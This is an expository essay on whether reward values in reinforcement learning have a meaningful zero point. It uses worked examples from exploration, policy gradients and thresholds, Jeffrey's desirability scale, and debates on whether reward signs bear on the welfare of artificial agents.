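Suppose an agent can choose from 1,000 foods and will eat 500 meals. It has tried two foods, with rewards of 1 and 3, and expects 0 from any food it hasn't tried. If it chooses greedily, it eats the second food at every meal. If we subtract 4 from every reward but leave that expectation at 0, the familiar foods give −3 and −1, so every unfamiliar food looks better. If all the original rewards are below 4, each new food gives less than 0 and the agent tries a different one at every meal. With unlimited time and enough exploration, both versions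 would settle on the same food, but their choices over these 500 meals are almost entirely different.

An observer could therefore detect a boundary at 0 in this agent's behaviour, but 0 is the agent's default guess about unfamiliar things and need not separate good foods from bad ones. If we also lower the guess from 0 to −4, the agent goes back to eating its favourite food.

A constant can also affect which habits an agent forms. Suppose an agent that finds some juice can approach it for a reward of 1 or ignore it for a reward of 0. A single logit, which starts at 0, controls the probability of approaching. With a learning rate of 1, one policy-gradient update gives these probabilities:

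| First action tried | Rewards of 1 and 0 | Rewards of −1 and −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | 0.622 | 0.378 |
| Ignore | 0.5 | 0.731 |

The logit rises by 0.25 on average in both columns, but an agent that approaches first becomes more likely to approach again in one version and less likely in the other. If the same logit controls how the agent treats milk, the two versions will also treat milk differently, even though neither has been trained on it. More training would make the two versions behave alike in this simple case. In a large network, the difference could last, because early behaviour affects what the agent does next and therefore what it learns from.

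Course slides from Stanford (2026) explain that the basic policy-gradient update makes actions in high-reward runs more likely and actions in negative-reward runs less likely. In their example, a simulated robot learning to walk receives a reward equal to its forward velocity. A robot that stands still receives 0, so the update does not change its policy. If a designer added 1 to every reward, the update would reinforce standing still. Subtracting a baseline that tracks the average reward removes this effect, because the baseline rises by the same amount.

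Some researchers conclude that in this kind of training we should see reward as a signal that strengthens or weakens whatever computations led to an action, rather than as a measure of how good an outcome is. A trained agent may seek out juice without representing the reward that trained it to do so. In that case, the sign of the reward indicates the direction of a past update, which may differ from the agent's current attitude to juice.

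### Continuing or trying something else

Another reply to the puzzle is based on the agent's design. Some simple organisms move by "run and tumble". They keep moving in the same direction while things are going well, and pick a new direction at random when things go badly. The two responses differ in kind because only the first specifies what to do next.

On one account, the human sense that a thought is appealing or unappealing evolved from a similar signal in a worm-like ancestor that we share with the roundworm *C. elegans*. If the idea of standing up seems appealing, you stand up; otherwise another idea replaces it more or less at random. Supporters of this account connect it with motivated reasoning, in which people easily think of ways that something they want could happen but struggle to do the same for something they don't want.

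This mechanism needs a threshold, and a natural choice is the value of starting again with a random plan. Suppose each direction pays 1, 3 or 8 per step with equal probability, so a random direction pays 4 on average. The best threshold is higher than 4, because an agent that draws a poor direction can tumble again after one step. With γ = 0.5, let W be the value of tumbling. An agent that keeps a direction only if it pays 8 gets 8/(1 − 0.5) = 16 from that direction, and from either of the others it gets one payment followed by another tumble:

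W = [16 + (1 + 0.5W) + (3 + 0.5W)]/3

This gives W = 10. Keeping a direction that gives a reward of x has a value of 2x, so the agent should keep it if x is at least 5.

If we add 10 to every payment, the best threshold also rises by 10, to 15, and an agent that has learned the new threshold behaves as before. An agent with a threshold fixed at 5 would now keep whichever direction it drew first. The best threshold also depends on the other possible payments. If the possible payments were 0, 1 and 3, it would be 1.75, so the agent would keep a direction that pays 3, which it abandons when 8 is possible. "Bad" here means worse than starting again, so an agent can reject something pleasant as bad.

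Another supposed asymmetry is that only attraction can guide an agent to an exact spot. A single beacon that attracts people can make someone stop at a chosen point in an open field. Beacons that repel people would have to surround the point, and someone who started outside the circle would probably avoid it.

However, the beacons differ because one marks the target and the other marks a few places to avoid, not because of the sign of the reward. Subtracting 1 from a reward of 1 at the target and 0 everywhere else gives 0 at the target and −1 everywhere else, and in an endless task both versions lead to the same optimal policy. The asymmetry may still matter for an agent designed with separate mechanisms for approach and avoidance, since each might be able to represent only a few places.

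### Possible zero points

If some natural reference point existed, we could call an outcome good when it was better than that point and bad when it was worse. Several candidates are available in the running example, and they disagree about the same plan. Staying in A forever has a return of 2:

| Reference point | Return | Staying in A forever, compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the task at once | 0 | +2 |
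| A random choice between staying in A and going to B to stay | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| The best plan from A | 3 | −1 |
| The best long-run average reward (3) at every step | 6 | −4 |

Adding c to every reward, including those after the end of the task, raises every return by 2c and leaves the last column unchanged. All four comparisons are therefore facts about the agent's rewards, but none shows that the reference point is neutral.

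Even the choice to end the task, which looks like the most promising evidence of a boundary, shows only whether the agent prefers continuing to stopping. As the earlier example with "quit" showed, adding a large enough negative constant to the rewards makes the agent quit if nothing follows the end. But suppose the state after the end has its own reward. An agent stays in B if the reward is 3 per step there and 0 in the state after the end. It also stays if these rewards are −1 and −4, because the end is even worse than B.

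We can rule out the second case by stipulating, as textbooks do, that the value is 0 once a task has ended. This follows from how the designer computes the return for a program, but it would be a substantial assumption for an animal. Natural selection favours animals that avoid death, whether or not their lives are pleasant, so an animal's efforts to stay alive are weak evidence about how it feels.

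Doing nothing is another possible zero, but behaviour doesn't show whether it is neutral. An animal that presses a lever often may be getting something good from each press, or it may find waiting painful and get some relief by pressing. It would press just as eagerly in either case, because rewards of 1 for pressing and 0 for waiting have the same gap as −2 and −3. Similarly, a person who eats a lot of ice cream after a breakup may be less miserable while eating it but still miserable. The simplest simulated agents have no resting state to use as a zero, because no time passes in their world until they act.

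The average reward has a different drawback. If an agent stays in B and subtracts its long-run average reward of 3, its centred reward is 0 at every step. It would also be 0 if the reward for staying in B were −100 and every other reward were lower. Measuring outcomes against what the agent expected in its current state has the same drawback. This baseline fits the common experience of being upset when something good fails to happen, because the expectation already included it. But a policy's advantages average zero in every state by definition, so they can show only whether an outcome was better or worse than expected, not whether a whole life was good or bad.

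### Jeffrey's zero

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a scale of value that seems to have a zero of its own. In *The Logic of Decision*, he assigned desirabilities to propositions, such as "it will rain tomorrow", instead of to outcomes or rewards. The desirability of a proposition is its news value, which means how welcome it would be to learn that it is true. If A and B cannot both be true, the desirability of "A or B" is a weighted average:

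Des(A or B) = Des(A) × P(A | A or B) + Des(B) × P(B | A or B)

Jeffrey also set the desirability of a tautology to 0. A tautology, such as "it will rain or it won't", is certain to be true, so learning it is no news. Good news then has positive desirability and bad news has negative desirability.

Suppose a lottery ticket has a 1% chance of a prize worth 100 and otherwise pays nothing. The ticket's expected value is 1, so winning has a desirability of 99 and losing has a desirability of −1. Losing is only slightly bad news because the owner already expected it. For any proposition A that is neither certain nor impossible,

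Des(not A) = −Des(A) × P(A)/P(not A)

which here gives −99 × 0.01/0.99 = −1.

Jeffrey sets the neutral point in this theory by adding the rule about tautologies. The averaging formula doesn't determine it, because the two probabilities on the right sum to 1, so adding 5 to every desirability raises both sides by 5. The book has a chapter called "Equivalent Scales", and according to Schwarz's *A note on the scaling of desirability*, Jeffrey himself treated the position of the zero as a matter of scaling in a 1977 paper.

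The rule reflects a real feature of the agent's preferences. The desirability of the tautology "A or not A" is a weighted average of the desirabilities of A and not A, so it lies between them. A proposition is therefore better than the tautology exactly when it is better than its own negation, and adding a constant to every desirability doesn't change this. An observer who knew how an agent ranked propositions could tell which of them were good news for it.

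But the boundary moves when the agent learns something. Suppose an agent in the running example doesn't know whether it is in A, where it will stay for a return of 2, or in B, where it will stay for a return of 6, and thinks the two equally likely. Its expected return is 4, so "I am in A" has a desirability of 2 − 4 = −2. Once the agent learns that it is in A, that proposition is certain. Its desirability is still −2 on the old scale, but rises to 0 if we require every certain proposition to have a desirability of 0, even though the agent's situation is no better.

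Schwarz uses a similar example to answer Orri Stefánsson, who argued in 2014 that a proposition cannot keep its desirability after the agent learns it, since it is no longer news. If we also assume that learning a proposition never changes its desirability, then every possible proposition must have a desirability of 0, which is absurd. Schwarz replies that the two assumptions use different scales. Stefánsson's moves the zero to match the agent's new beliefs, while the other keeps the values of the possible worlds fixed.

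Everyday intuitions support both scales. Suppose A and B are independent and each is worth $5 to you. If B is already true, you would pay $5 for A, which suggests measuring A from the new starting point. Richard Bradley made this argument in 1999. But if you were asked how happy you would be in a world where both are true, the natural answer would count both. Schwarz compares the disagreement to arguing about whether temperature is really in Celsius or Fahrenheit, and warns against drawing substantive conclusions from the choice of scale.

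Even with the zero fixed, we need to know what the agent believes before we can say that one piece of news is twice as good as another. In the example, A and B had probabilities of 0.5 each and desirabilities of −2 and 2. Probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75 with desirabilities of −4 and 1.33 give the same ranking, with B above the tautology and A below it, and their weighted average is still 0. More generally, for a suitable constant k, we can multiply the probability of each proposition by 1 + k × Des and divide its desirability by the same factor without changing the ranking. This preserves the sign of each desirability but changes the ratios between them.

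### What the sign of a reward implies about welfare

If some artificial agents have experiences that matter morally, it would be important to know whether they are pleasant or unpleasant. In *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, Tomasik (2014) argues that reinforcement learning in computers has striking parallels with learning from reward and punishment in animal and human brains, and that present-day agents therefore have very small but nonzero ethical importance. The argument is most plausible if sentience comes in degrees. Tomasik argues that even someone who thinks a system is either conscious or not should give some probability to these programs having morally relevant experiences.

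Adding a large constant to every reward does not seem to prevent suffering, though it would if negative rewards were painful and positive ones pleasant. Lenhart Schubert, whom Tomasik quotes, argued that if the shift doesn't change a robot's behaviour, the robot will still yell for help when it is injured.

A uniform shift can change how an agent learns, so the objection is strongest when learning stays the same too. Wiewiora's result about starting values gives such a case. If we add c to every reward of a Q-learner in an endless task and c/(1 − γ) to every starting action value, the two changes cancel, and a greedy or Boltzmann agent has the same errors, updates and choices at every step. With γ = 0.5 and c = 10, for example, the only differences are that each reward is 10 higher and each stored action value is 20 higher.

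The two agents should feel the same if pleasure and pain lie in the error signal. But if those feelings lie in the reward itself, adding 10 can turn a miserable agent into a happy one, although no other process in the agent changes. That view is consistent, but it would make an agent's happiness depend on a number that a programmer could choose for convenience. Schubert's objection shows only that a change of numbers is a poor reason to think the original robot's pain has ended, not that the robot was in pain to begin with.

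The post *Artificial suffering and Pascal's mugging* argues that if welfare is read directly from reward numbers, apparent welfare grows exponentially with the computing resources used, because more resources can store rewards with more digits. Training agents on enormous rewards then becomes the best thing an altruist can do, a conclusion the post describes as absurd. Ten more binary digits would make the largest possible reward about a thousand times larger. But if a designer multiplied all of a Boltzmann agent's rewards by 1,000 and divided β by 1,000, its finished policy would not change.

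Another approach looks at the role a state plays inside the agent. On one proposal, a pleasant or unpleasant experience is a state that picks out some action, object or situation and motivates the agent to continue or stop, or to approach or withdraw. The state feeds into further processing instead of causing the action directly. An animal that turns left at a junction purely from conditioning would not meet this condition, even if rewards had produced the habit.

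On this proposal, the difference between positive and negative depends on how the agent is organised, so adding a constant to the rewards need not affect it. But an agent may stop an activity either because the activity is unpleasant or because something better is available. The agent in the running example leaves A, where the reward is 1 per step, because the reward in B is 3. If we classified its state in A as unpleasant because it leaves, we would have to reclassify the same state as pleasant when the door jams and the agent stays. To avoid this, the theory would need to identify withdrawal that doesn't depend on having a better alternative, which would require evidence about the agent's internal processes as well as its choices.

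The problem extends beyond machines. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* notes that little is known about sources of ill-being other than pain and felt unpleasantness, and asks whether this affects our ability to tell which individuals are above or below the zero level for lifetime welfare. It also asks whether the duration of an experience should be measured by the clock or as the subject experiences it.

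Duration makes the position of zero important. Suppose we measure the welfare of a life by adding up the welfare of its moments. One agent lives for 100 steps with a welfare of 1 per step, and another lives for 10 steps with a welfare of 3 per step. Their totals are 100 and 30, so the longer life contains more welfare. If the true zero is 2 units higher, the totals are −100 and 10, and it would have been better if the first agent had never existed. Each agent might make the same choices on either scale.
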